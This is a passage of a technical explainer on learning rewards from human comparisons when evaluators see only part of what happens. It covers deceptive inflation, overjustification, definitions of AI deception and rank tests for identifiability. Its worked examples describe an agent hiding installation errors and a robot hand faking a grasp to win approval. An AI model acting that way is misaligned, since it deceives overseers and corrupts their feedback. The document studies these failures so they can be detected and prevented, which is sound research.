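| 6, −20, 4, 10 | Action d leads to b 10% of the time | c | 7 | 4 | d, 7 |
| 10, 6, 2, 0 | Action a leads to d half the time | b | 8 | 6 | b, 6 |
| 10, 6, 2, 0 | Action b leads to d half the time | a | 8 | 10 | a, 10 |

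In the top row, the learner's choice is better than it looks but worse than a, which the learner avoids because a looks the same as the disastrous b. Relative to a, the underestimation error falls from 15 to 1 and the true return falls from 10 to 4, so this meets the definition of overjustification. The name fits poorly here, because the learner reduced the error by avoiding an action the evaluator undervalued, not by showing that the action is good.

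The choice in the second row is worse than it looks and loses 3. It shows both failures relative to d, because E⁺ rises from 1.3 to 3 and E⁻ falls from 2.7 to 0. Comparing always attempting with always skipping in the simplified installation example also shows both failures.

In the last two rows, the learner picks the best action, even though the evaluator overrates it by 2 in one and underrates it by 2 in the other. We therefore can't infer from the size of the error whether the learner chose badly. For answers that are simply right or wrong, E⁺ is the share that are wrong but accepted, which researchers can measure in language models. But to know whether training made the model worse, they also need to know how often it was right before training.

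The third row also shows why the choice of reference policy matters. If the reference is action c, which has a true return of 2 and an observation return of 1, switching to b triples the true return but also raises E⁺ from 0 to 2 and J_obs from 1 to 8. This large improvement is therefore deceptive inflation by definition. Emmons tells Filan that he and his co-authors were reluctant to publish a definition that accepts any reference policy, because the wrong choice can change its meaning so much. The final paper's definition does accept any reference, although the theorem uses an optimal one.

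Using the optimal policy as the reference has a drawback too. Filan points out that the optimal policy might keep people unusually well informed as a by-product, so a policy that merely told them less could count as deceptive. Emmons and his co-authors had considered a similar puzzle, in which an agent stands still instead of reading someone the phone book. The reading would leave the listener better informed, but it would be odd to call the silent agent deceptive. Their definition avoids this result because it considers only errors about the return, and most people don't care what is in the phone book. For Filan's case, Emmons suggests using a sensible reference policy that is helpful but lacks the optimal policy's skill at teaching.

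### Is it deception if nobody intends it?

Lang and colleagues base their use of "deceptive" on *AI Deception* (2023), in which Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as regularly causing others to believe falsehoods, as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The rise in E⁺ represents the false beliefs, and the rise in J_obs represents the other outcome. Park and colleagues leave intent out of their definition because it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs and goals. They argue that what matters for managing risk is whether a system regularly behaves in ways that we would call deceptive in a human. Emmons likewise wanted a definition that doesn't depend on what happens inside the agent. He calls it deception if a robot learns by trial and error to do something that gives people worse beliefs and wins their approval.

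This departs from what *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes as a standard view in philosophy, that deceiving people means intentionally causing them to have a false belief, so misleading them by accident does not count.

In 2023, Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt proposed a definition that keeps intention but makes it testable from behavior. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarize it. An agent S deceives a target T about a claim if three conditions hold:

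- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes the claim, and the claim is false.
- S does not believe the claim.

Here, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the claim to be false. An agent intends an outcome if, roughly, another policy would serve it just as well once that outcome was guaranteed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the insurance money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were guaranteed. He would still want to start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect.

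Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition to a game in which a player is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. The player gains 2 if the opponent does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent wants to attack only weak players, and attacks those who retreat, so the player's best policy is always to defend. A weak player that defends meets the definition of deception. The opponent acts on the false belief that the player is strong, and the player defends in order to prevent an attack, since it would rather retreat if the opponent were certain not to attack.

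The robot hand can pass the same test for intention if the evaluator's rating is treated as the decision. In the version where a failed grasp is visible, hovering earns a rating of 3, while trying to grasp earns 2.625 on average. If trying to grasp were guaranteed a rating of 3, an agent that maximizes J_obs would have no reason to prefer hovering, so it hovers to get the higher rating. It is less clear which agent has this intention. Sahbane and colleagues use "agent" for a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A hand that is still in training would adapt, but a finished hand that repeats the same movements might not. In that case, by this test, the intention belongs to the training process and not to the hand.

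The two definitions differ most over behavior that misleads people but was not selected for that effect. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, note that requiring intent excludes accidental misleading. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program announces that it will trade and not admit it, but it doesn't conceal anything in order to mislead. Shkolnikov considers the definition from Park and colleagues useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model selected a behavior. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, similarly argues that behavioral definitions do not consistently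 separate deception from error.

These objections have little force against the theorem, because it assumes a policy that maximizes J_obs. Such a policy has been selected for how its behavior appears, even if nobody wanted it to mislead. By contrast, another survey, *AI Deception* (2025), describes deceptive reinforcement learning, in which designers explicitly reward an agent for manipulating an observer's beliefs. Emmons relies on selection in his example of a robot that opens a refrigerator, after which a confused person believes it has cleaned the whole house. He would call this deception if the belief wins the robot more approval, because training will then reinforce the behavior. Without that extra approval, training would not favor opening refrigerators.

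The objections are stronger when someone applies the formal definition to a system whose training they do not know. The definition compares averages and does not require that the evaluator's false beliefs cause the behavior. Researchers could test for that cause by repeating the training with evaluators who can see whether the hand is holding the ball. If the hand then learns to grasp, that is good evidence that it hovered because of how hovering looked to the original evaluators.

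## Testing whether the true return can be identified

A naive learner goes wrong because it has a false model of the evaluator, so suppose we correct the model. The learner now knows the belief matrix B, the value of β, and which two observation sequences the evaluator saw in each comparison. Comparisons are unlimited, as before. The learner can put the evaluator's expected returns into the Boltzmann rule and look for a return function that explains the choices. A return function is *feedback-compatible* if it would produce the same choice probabilities as the true return function G. G is always feedback-compatible, but other return functions may be too, in which case more data will not help the learner choose between them.

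In the simplified installation example, a visible success is worth 11, a skipped attempt 1, and a hidden failure −5. A silent log could mean either of the last two, and the evaluator considers them equally likely, so it values the log at −2. A learner that knows these odds can infer that the two returns average −2, but not which is higher. Returns of −5 for skipping and 1 for hiding a failure have the same average, and so do returns of −100 and 96.

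### Changes that no comparison can reveal

Lang and colleagues used the kernel and image of a matrix to work out exactly which return functions are feedback-compatible.

The belief matrix B turns a return function into a list of expected returns, one for each observation sequence. Its *kernel*, ker B, is the set of changes to the return function that leave this list unchanged. In the example, we can add any amount to the return for skipping if we subtract the same amount from the return for hiding a failure. In general, a change belongs to the kernel if it averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every observation sequence.

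Considering the kernel alone can overstate the problem, because returns are sums of rewards. One state may occur in several state sequences, so changing its reward changes several returns at once. The *return matrix* Γ, which maps rewards to returns, has a row for each state sequence and a column for each state. Each entry is the discounted number of times the state occurs in the sequence. In the toy robot hand example, an episode that goes from apart to holding has the row (1, 0, 0.5) for apart, hovering and holding. Multiplying this row by the rewards 1, 0 and 4 gives the return, 3. The *image* of Γ, im Γ, is the set of return functions that some choice of rewards can produce.

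The *ambiguity*, ker B ∩ im Γ, is the set of changes to the return that can be written as sums of rewards but cannot be detected from the evaluator's choices.

### What the feedback determines

Lang and colleagues' theorem says that a return function G̃ built from rewards is feedback-compatible exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where G′ belongs to the ambiguity and c is a constant.

To prove this, suppose first that G̃ and G produce the same choice probabilities. Inverting the sigmoid shows that the differences inside it must be equal for every pair of observation sequences:

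(B·G̃)(o) − (B·G̃)(o′) = (B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′).

Rearranging shows that B·(G̃ − G) has the same value for o as for o′. It therefore has one value, c, for all observation sequences. Each row of B sums to 1, so B also turns the constant return function c into c. Subtracting it leaves

B·(G̃ − G − c) = 0.

So the change G′ = G̃ − G − c belongs to ker B. It also belongs to im Γ, because G̃, G and the constant c all come from rewards. All episodes have the same length, so a reward of c/(1 + γ + … + γᵀ) for every state gives every episode a return of c.

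For the other direction, adding any G′ in the ambiguity to G changes none of the evaluator's expected returns, and adding c shifts them all equally. The differences between them stay the same, so the choice probabilities do too.

Feedback therefore determines the return up to a constant exactly when the ambiguity contains only zero. With full observation, B is the identity matrix and its kernel is {0}, which gives the earlier result. The freedom that Skalse and colleagues found in that case affected rewards but not the ranking of policies, whereas an ambiguity in the return can change the ranking. Suppose G′ belongs to the ambiguity and gives one policy a higher average than another. Because every multiple of G′ also belongs to the ambiguity, adding a large enough multiple to the true return produces a return function that fits the feedback and ranks that policy higher, however much worse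 it truly is.

Some ambiguities are harmless. Suppose that a coin flip at the start of each episode adds either 0 or 2 to the return, and the evaluator never learns the result. The feedback doesn't determine what heads and tails are each worth. But no policy can influence the coin, so every return function compatible with the feedback still ranks the policies correctly. A nonzero ambiguity is therefore a reason to check whether any G′ in it has a different average under different policies.

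### A test with two ranks

The theorem leads to a procedure that one can carry out on any small model:

1. List the state sequences that can occur and the observation sequences that they can produce.
2. Write down Γ by counting how often each state occurs in each state sequence, with discounting.
3. Write down B from what the evaluator believes after each observation sequence.
4. Calculate the product BΓ, and compare its rank with the rank of Γ.

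The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The dimension of the ambiguity is

rank(Γ) − rank(BΓ).

This follows from the rank-nullity theorem. Returns can vary in rank(Γ) independent ways, and rank(BΓ) of these change what the evaluator expects. B maps the rest to zero. In the simplified installation example, the ranks are 3 and 2, so one dimension is missing, which is the trade-off between skipping and hiding a failure.

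If the ranks differ, one can find the changes responsible by solving for the rewards that BΓ turns into zero and multiplying them by Γ. Lang and Forré show that this gives exactly the ambiguity. They also state the condition for success in a form that shows how a learner can recover the return. Each row of BΓ lists how often the evaluator expects each state to have occurred, given what they saw. If every row of Γ is a weighted sum of these rows, there is a matrix Z of weights with Γ = ZBΓ. Multiplying both sides by the true rewards gives G = Z(B·G), so Z turns the evaluator's expected returns back into true returns.

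The number of state sequences grows exponentially with the length of an episode, so these matrices are too large to write out for a chatbot or a software agent. The test is more useful on a simplified model of a task, where it can show which outcomes the evaluators' choices don't distinguish.

### Conditions that are sufficient but not necessary

Lang and colleagues distinguish three conditions, each of which guarantees that the feedback determines the return up to a constant:

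| Condition | In terms of ranks | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| ker B = {0} | rank(B) = number of state sequences | The evaluator's expectations fix the return, even if returns are not sums of rewards |
| ker(BΓ) = {0} | rank(BΓ) = number of states | The feedback fixes every state's reward, up to a constant, and therefore the return |
| ker B ∩ im Γ = {0} | rank(BΓ) = rank(Γ) | The feedback fixes the return |

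Only the condition in the bottom row is also necessary. The other two each imply it, but neither implies the other. For example, suppose the only possible episode goes from a to b. An evaluator who knows this has a belief matrix with the single entry 1, so ker B = {0}. But raising the reward of a by 1 and lowering the reward of b by 1/γ leaves the return unchanged, so the rewards are not uniquely determined.

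The condition on B alone fails whenever observations are deterministic and at least two state sequences produce the same observations. There are then fewer observation sequences than state sequences, so B has fewer rows than columns and therefore has a nonzero kernel. If the evaluator considers only explanations that fit what they saw, a log with k possible explanations leaves k − 1 returns free to vary. Whether the true return can still be recovered depends on Γ.

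### Two kinds of success with the same log

In the full version of Lang and colleagues' CUDA example, the assistant can choose whether to discard error messages when it tries to install CUDA. It can also try to install CUDA before the driver, which always fails. There are eight state sequences and five logs. The table below shows the undiscounted true returns next to two other return functions. We assume that the evaluator considers sequences equally likely when they produce the same log.

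| What happened | Log | True return | Alternative X | Alternative Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at once | Empty | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Failed without driver, error hidden | Empty | −6 | −6 | −2 |
| Failed without driver, error logged | Error | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Driver, then stopped | Driver | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Driver, then failed, error hidden | Driver | −5 | −5 | −1 |
| Driver, then failed, error logged | Driver, error | −4 | −4 | −4 |
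| Driver, then CUDA, errors shown | Driver, CUDA | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Driver, then CUDA, errors discarded | Driver, CUDA | 11 | 21 | 11 |

All three return functions give each log the same expected value, so they are all feedback-compatible, but they don't all have the same best policy. Suppose an attempt with the driver in place succeeds half the time. Under the true return, the best policy is to attempt the installation with errors shown, which averages 3.5, against 3 with errors discarded. Under alternative X, discarding errors averages 8 and showing them averages −1.5. Under alternative Y, the averages are 5 and 3.5. With either alternative, even a learner with a perfect model of the evaluator could train the assistant to hide its errors.

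Alternative X relies on a successful installation leaving the same log whether or not the assistant was prepared to hide a failure. The evaluator can't tell these two kinds of success apart, so the evaluator's choices determine only their average value. Lang and colleagues use this to show that the feedback is compatible with an arbitrarily high reward for succeeding while discarding errors.

The rank test also finds alternative Y. The rank of Γ is 6, although there are seven states, because every episode consists of the starting state and three others. Lowering the starting reward by 3 and raising all the other rewards by 1 therefore leaves every episode's return unchanged. The rank of BΓ is 4, two less than the rank of Γ, so the ambiguity has two dimensions. One shifts value between the two kinds of success, and the other between stopping and hiding a failure.

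The trade-off between stopping and hiding a failure disappears if the evaluator is more suspicious of one log than of another. Suppose the evaluator gives a hidden failure a 50% chance after seeing only the driver, but 25% after an empty log. These logs are then worth −2 and −1.5. The logged failures are worth −4 with the driver and −5 without it, so the driver itself is worth 1. If suspicion were equal, the log with the driver would therefore be worth 1 more than the empty log, but it is worth 0.5 less. The extra 25 percentage points of suspicion account for this gap of 1.5, so a hidden failure must be 1.5/0.25 = 6 worse than stopping, which is correct. Lang and colleagues assume equal suspicion to simplify the algebra, and they note that unequal suspicion would not lead to fundamentally different behavior in their analysis of the naive learner. For an informed learner, the assumption adds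 a dimension of ambiguity. With or without it, the learner cannot separate the values of the two kinds of success, because each occurs in only one state sequence and both produce the same log.

### When sequences share states

The NumPy example also has a blind spot, because "Python, then stopped" and "Python, then NumPy" look the same unless the assistant asks for detailed logs. With six state sequences and five logs, B has a nonzero kernel. But Γ and BΓ both have rank 5, so here the feedback determines the return.

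The missing information comes from failures, which are always visible. Rewards belong to states, so without discounting a failed installation costs as much after Python as it does at the start. This gives the equation

G(Python, then stopped) = G(Python, then failure) + G(stopped at once) − G(failure at once).

The evaluator can recognize all three sequences on the right. If Python is worth 1, NumPy 5 and a failure −1, the three returns are 0, 0 and −1, so stopping after Python must be worth 1. If the evaluator thinks a silent success is as likely as stopping, they value the log that shows only Python at 3.5. A silent success must therefore be worth 2 × 3.5 − 1 = 6, which is correct. If the learner's returns are all too high by some constant, the calculated values are too high by the same constant, which is harmless.

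The method works as long as the evaluator assigns a positive probability to a silent success. If that probability is zero, the evaluator's choices contain no information about what a silent success is worth, and the rank of BΓ falls to 4. This example meets only the exact condition in the table, because B has a nontrivial kernel and the feedback does not determine the individual rewards. The restriction to one reward per state lets an informed learner recover G, although it kept a naive learner from representing G_obs in this example.

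The assumption that returns are sums of state rewards could be false. Suppose people mind a failed NumPy installation more once Python is working, so that "Python, then failure" is really worth −1. The learner would then infer a return of 0 instead of 1 for stopping after Python, and 7 instead of 6 for a silent success. If we drop the assumption, im Γ no longer rules anything out, and the ambiguity is the whole kernel of B.

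Another case is the environment in which the naive learner hid bad luck or paid to reveal good luck. As described earlier, with episodes that start in the look-alike states a and b and end in c, it produces only two observation sequences, and a single difference between them can't fix the values of both a and b. In Lang and colleagues' full version, some episodes also begin in c and stay there, which provides a baseline. Set the reward of c to 0, with a discount factor of 0.5. When a is the bad place to start, the evaluator values the ambiguous sequence at −4 and the revealing one at −9. The learner has to solve

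0.5 R(a) + 0.5 R(b) = −4 and R(a) + 0.5 R(b) = −9,

which gives R(a) = −10 and R(b) = 2. A learner with the right model can therefore avoid both failures here. There is one exception. If the evaluator gives b a probability of exactly one third after the ambiguous sequence, the equation on the left becomes two thirds of the equation on the right, and the learner has one equation for two unknowns.

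### Telling states apart by how long they last

Two states that look the same in any single observation can still be distinguishable over time. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an environment has one recognizable state and two that look alike but tend to last for different lengths of time. For instance, a service could be online, offline for useful maintenance, or offline because of a fault, while the evaluator sees only whether it is online. Maintenance and faults begin equally often, but at each step maintenance continues with probability 80% and a fault with probability 20%. Each episode has four time points and starts with the service online.

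An evaluator who knows these probabilities and reasons correctly believes there is an 80% probability that a one-step outage was a fault, because most faults end at once. After a two-step outage, a fault and maintenance are equally likely, since 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8. Let m and f be the rewards for each step of maintenance and of a fault, with a reward of 0 for being online and no discounting. The expected returns are 0.2m + 0.8f after the short outage and m + f after the long one. If the learner can tell from the evaluator's choices that these returns are 0 and 3, it can infer that m = 4 and f = −1.

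If maintenance and faults were equally persistent, each would have a probability of 50% after any outage. The evaluator's choices would then reveal only the sum of m and f.

In this example, the feedback determines all the rewards up to a constant, so ker(BΓ) = {0} even though ker B ≠ {0}. Lang and colleagues assume here that the evaluator knows the agent's policy and reasons as a perfect Bayesian, but the algebra requires only that the evaluator's beliefs change with the length of the outage and that the learner know those beliefs, whether or not they are correct.

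### Single choices

When sequences share no states, the ambiguity does not shrink in this way. Lang and colleagues prove that every return function is possible if the state sequences can be ordered so that each contains a state absent from all earlier ones. The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, where the agent makes one choice and receives one reward. The same holds for a chatbot that receives a single reward for each whole answer, unless the learner adds assumptions about how answers resemble one another. In these tasks, the ambiguity is all of ker B.

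Even with three actions, the feedback can be compatible with returns that rank the worst action first. Suppose that actions a, b and c have true returns of 0, 4 and 10. The evaluator can recognize b, but a and c look the same. The evaluator considers a and c equally likely when they see this shared appearance, so they value it at 5. Returns of 6, 4 and 4 would produce the same feedback but make a the best action. Lang and colleagues show that some compatible return function ranks a first whatever the true returns are. The same is true of c, provided that the evaluator gives both a and c some probability when they see the shared appearance. It isn't true of b in this case, because a and c must average 5, so at least one of them must have a return above b's 4.

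### Adding an example or an assumption

In Lang and Forré's model of beliefs about features, two other matrices replace B and Γ. One contains the strength the evaluator believes each feature has in each episode they judge, and the other contains the true strengths. The return is a weighted sum of the true strengths. The ambiguity vanishes if every episode's list of true strengths is a weighted sum of the lists of believed strengths. This version of the test also covers evaluators who see everything but do not understand it.

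In one example, an evaluator judges four pieces of code. The relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece has a vulnerability, but the evaluator misses it, so none of the four judgments involves that feature. The feedback is therefore compatible with any weight for vulnerabilities, including a positive one that would train a model to produce them. Adding a fifth piece of code whose vulnerability the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity. The evaluator still misjudges the original piece, but this doesn't bring the ambiguity back, because the learner knows what the evaluator believed about that piece.

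Outside knowledge can replace a missing observation. Lang and Forré imagine a child, Alice, who rates stories according to four features. She gives −3 to a story with rule-breaking and a moral lesson, and 1 to a story with non-linear storytelling and a moral lesson. A third story has three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons, and she gives it 4. The ratings imply weights of −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. None of the stories is scary, so the ratings don't determine the weight for scariness. If we know in advance that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, that weight must be 1. The assumption rules out all but one of the possible returns that fit Alice's ratings. The learner then depends on the assumption being true, as it does in the NumPy example.

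### Noisy observations

Random errors in what the evaluator sees can do less damage than a reliable view with a blind spot. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, there are two actions, a and b, with returns of −1 and 2. The evaluator receives a report that names the correct action two times out of three. They consider both actions equally likely beforehand, so they trust the report with a probability of 2/3:

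- report of a: 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0
- report of b: 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 2 = 1

With β = 1, the evaluator prefers a report of b to a report of a about 73% of the time, and the learner infers that the reports differ in value by 1. The noise has shrunk the true difference by a factor of three, so the learner recovers it by multiplying by three. This is possible because B has an inverse. For reports that are correct with probability q, the factor is 1/(2q − 1). At q = 0.51 it is 50, so any error in the estimated choice frequencies also grows about fiftyfold. This case still passes the rank test, because the test assumes unlimited data. The rank of BΓ falls only at q = 0.5.

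It would be natural to expect that noise does no lasting harm as long as each state produces its own distribution of observations. Lang and colleagues give a counterexample with three states and three possible observations:

| | Observation 1 | Observation 2 | Observation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| State 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| State 3 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The rows all differ, so anyone who could watch the same state many times would eventually recognize it. But the bottom row, for state 3, is the average of the other two. Suppose the evaluator sees one observation per episode and considers the states equally likely beforehand. Whatever they observe, the probability of state 3 stays at 1/3. The evaluator therefore always expects a return of 2, whether the returns of the three states are 0, 0 and 6 or 4, 4 and −2. In both cases they choose at random, so the learner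 can't tell whether state 3 is the best or the worst.

A second, independent look at the same state would resolve this. If one look gives observation 1 and the other gives observation 2, the probability of state 3 rises to 0.36, and the evaluator would expect 2.16 under the first set of returns and 1.84 under the second. If both looks give observation 3, the evaluator would expect 2 under either set, so the two sets of returns lead to opposite preferences between these pairs of observations.

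### When the learner does not know what the evaluator saw

So far, the learner has known which observations the evaluator based each choice on. This is realistic if a program generates the evaluator's screen and can send the learner a copy. If the evaluator watches a robot in a room, the learner may know only what happened and how likely each observation was. The choice frequencies the learner sees are then averages over the possible observations.

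Deterministic observations cause no extra difficulty, since the learner can look up what each state sequence looks like. For random observations, Lang and colleagues add a step in which the learner first undoes the averaging and only then inverts the sigmoid. The noisy reports show how this works. When the actions are b and a, there are four possible combinations of reports:

- Both reports are correct, with probability 4/9. The evaluator prefers b with some unknown probability x.
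- The reports name the same action, with probability 4/9. The evaluator chooses at random.
- Both reports are wrong, with probability 1/9. The evaluator prefers b with probability 1 − x.

These add up to a probability of (1 + x)/3 that the evaluator prefers b. The learner observes a frequency of 57.7%, so x must be 73.1%. Inverting the sigmoid gives a difference of 1 between the reports, and correcting for the noise gives a difference of 3 between the actions. A naive learner that applied the inverse sigmoid directly to 57.7% would infer a difference of only 0.31.

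Lang and colleagues prove a general version using the *observation matrix*, which has a row for each state sequence, a column for each observation sequence, and the probabilities of the observations as entries. If its kernel is {0}, the averaging loses no information, and the learner can recover how often the evaluator prefers each observation sequence to each other one. Identification then depends on the ambiguity, as before. If the matrix is also square, and the evaluator reasons as a Bayesian who rules out no state sequence in advance, then B has an inverse too, so an evaluator who sees noisy versions of the state sequences poses no problem in principle.

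This condition on the observation matrix is sufficient but not necessary. In the environment with a single episode from a to b, suppose a produces one of two observations at random. The observation matrix then has one row and two columns, so its kernel is not {0}. But because there is only one return, it can be inferred without undoing any averages that the evaluator values both observation sequences equally and chooses between them at random.

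In all of these cases, the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs and the probabilities of the observations. It does not need the exact value of β, because a wrong value multiplies all the inferred differences by the same positive number, which does not change the ranking of policies. Doing without the beliefs is harder. In the installation example, an evaluator who values a silent log at −2 may consider outcomes worth 1 and −5 equally likely, or may be certain of a hidden failure that they value at −2. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for a model in which evaluators have limited attention and fall back on defaults. Without restrictions on the attention and defaults, comparisons cannot separate their effects from those of the reward.

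## Evaluators with limited attention or a truncated view

A belief matrix describes evaluators whose screens don't show a decisive fact. Evaluators can also overlook a fact that is on the screen because finding it takes too much effort, a problem Wenqian Xing models in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. Or the clip they are judging may end too soon to show the fact, which Marklund and Van Roy (2024) model in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*.

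### Close pairs and hidden differences

Suppose the software assistant's log does report the failed installation, but on line 4,000. An evaluator with an hour to spare would find the message, and one with two minutes probably wouldn't. Xing assumes that an evaluator picks one option over another with a probability p that satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = d + mΔ.

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of the choice. Δ is the true difference in value, which the evaluator would see after taking in all the relevant evidence. The *attention multiplier* m is zero or positive and can vary from pair to pair. The *default* d is a pull towards one option for reasons unrelated to its value, such as its position on the screen. The Boltzmann rule is the special case in which d is zero and m equals β for every pair.

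The equation is modeled on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people choose how much to find out, given that gathering information takes time and effort. If each unit of information lowers utility by κ, the best strategy leads to log-odds of this form with m = 1/κ. That derivation applies only to a given state of the evidence and to evaluators who never become certain, so Xing treats the equation as an assumption motivated by the theory.

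When m is small, a large difference in value can look like a small one. Two nearly identical summaries might differ in value by 0.2, and if m = 1, evaluators pick the better one 55% of the time. Two other summaries might differ by 4 because one cites a study that doesn't exist. If few evaluators check citations, so that m = 0.05, they also pick the better one 55% of the time. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule infers a difference of 0.2 in both cases. Xing therefore recommends being especially suspicious of near-even splits when safety is at stake.

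A default can lead most evaluators to choose the worse option. For example, if the better option leads by 1, m is 0.5, and a more familiar format adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the worse option, 62% of evaluators choose the worse one.

### Testing whether any reward fits

If a single reward explains the choices, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two items' scores. These differences sum to zero around any loop of comparisons, since (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0. Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, a single reward explains the choices. We can find it by setting one item's score to zero and adding up log-odds along a path of comparisons to each other item, because every path gives the same answer.

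Data from evaluators who pay equal attention to every pair pass this test, because equal attention only rescales the reward. Some defaults also produce data that pass. For example, if evaluators add the same bonus to every well-formatted answer, a reward that includes the bonus will fit the data perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues show that data also pass if the winner and loser of each comparison come from two independent sources, such as a "good" and a "bad" text generator. Passing the test is therefore not evidence that the fitted reward measures what people value.

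Attention that varies from pair to pair usually fails the test, and the fitted reward can then rank items wrongly even if every majority is right. In Xing's example, items A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. At one of the scales that Xing considers, the numbers are:

| Pair | True difference | Attention multiplier | Log-odds | Evaluators who pick the better item | Share predicted by the fitted reward |
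|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The loop from A to B to C and back sums to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2 rather than 0, so no reward function fits. If each pair is equally common in the data, the usual fitting procedure gives A a score of 0.98, B a score of 1.11 and C a score of 0. It ranks B first, although A is better and most evaluators preferred it to B.

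This happens because C's faults are obvious next to B and hard to notice next to A. B's easy wins against C suggest that B is better than A by 1.6, while the direct comparison suggests that A is better by 0.4. The fit falls between these two estimates. With twice as many comparisons of A and B as of each other pair, it would rank A above B. The evaluators make no systematic mistake about any pair, so the wrong ranking comes from the learner's assumption that their attention is constant.

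The majorities here form a consistent order, so looking for contradictory majorities would not have exposed the problem. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, split log-odds into a part that a single score can explain and a cyclic remainder. Majorities contradict one another only when the cyclic remainder dominates.

### Why more comparisons may not help

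Even a learner that models limited attention can't correct for it from the choices alone. Suppose evaluators choose A over B 55% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.2. These choices fit exactly if A is worse than B by 10, m is 0.1, and the default is 0.2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.2 in favor of A. The default can be set this way for each pair separately, so any reward is compatible with any set of choices. Using a larger reward model or collecting more votes doesn't change this.

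If we know that there are no defaults, the majorities reveal the order of the items. But any reward with that order still fits, because we can choose any size for the gap between two items and set m to the log-odds divided by that gap. As with evaluators who never make mistakes, the order may not be enough to determine the best policy when outcomes depend on chance.

Low attention increases the number of choices a learner must observe, even if the learner knows m, knows that there is no default, and only wants to find out which of two options is better. Let δ be the size of the gap between the two options. When mδ is small, the evaluator chooses the better option with probability of about 1/2 + mδ/4, because the sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 at zero. The observed frequency in n choices has a standard error of about 1/(2√n), so the learner needs on the order of 4/(mδ)² choices to detect the difference.

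Xing proves a matching limit: no method can keep the probability of error at 5% or below with fewer than 3.24/(mδ)² choices. For the summary with the invented citation, mδ is 0.2, so the minimum is 81 choices. With a tenth of the attention, the minimum would be 8,100, and if m were zero, no number would be enough. Choosing pairs adaptively doesn't remove the limit and may even waste effort, because near-even pairs are the most informative to ask about under the standard model, and hidden differences produce near-even pairs.

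### Evidence from votes and response times

Xing searched votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models, for loops that don't sum to zero. The data had 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties (31% of the votes), kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and took the largest connected group. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

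Sampling noise alone produces some cyclic variation, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting single score. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the real log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in the simulations, and only 0.8% of the simulations reached or exceeded 4.2%. So no single score per model explains the votes, but the misfit is tiny. The best-fitting score loses 0.0034 bits of information per vote, close to the 0.0038 that the theory predicts from the size of the cyclic part, and some of that loss is noise. The evidence against a single score is also weaker when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

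The votes don't show that attention is the cause, because they pool many people and prompts, and pooling can produce the same pattern, as Xing notes. Suppose half the voters give three items scores of 4, 2 and 0, the other half see no difference between them, and each voter follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The pooled log-odds are 0.80 for the top item over the middle one and 0.80 for the middle over the bottom. If a single Boltzmann rule described the pooled votes, the log-odds for the top over the bottom would be the sum of these, 1.60, but they are 1.05.

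Xing's other case study uses an experiment in which the true differences are known. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants saw two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the gap between the bars at up to three levels in either direction. The slope of the log-odds, which corresponds to m, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. For a gap of one level, a slope of 0.45 means being right 61% of the time, and a slope of 2.70 means being right 94% of the time. The slope reflects effort and eyesight as well as attention, so the experiment shows that m varies but not why.

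A choice provided 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how large the gap was, while the response time provided 0.035 bits about the gap's size. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. They also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer, much as people favor a default. Each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, although people may also look longer at the bar they are about to choose.

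Response times probably couldn't distinguish pairs with nearly equal rewards from pairs whose differences are hidden. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a standard model in which evidence accumulates at a rate equal to the reward difference Δ, plus noise, until the person decides. If inattention slows this rate to mΔ, both the choice and the response time depend only on that product. A pair that differs only by a hidden flaw would then take as long to judge as a real tie. The bar experiment doesn't test this case because its gaps were visible.

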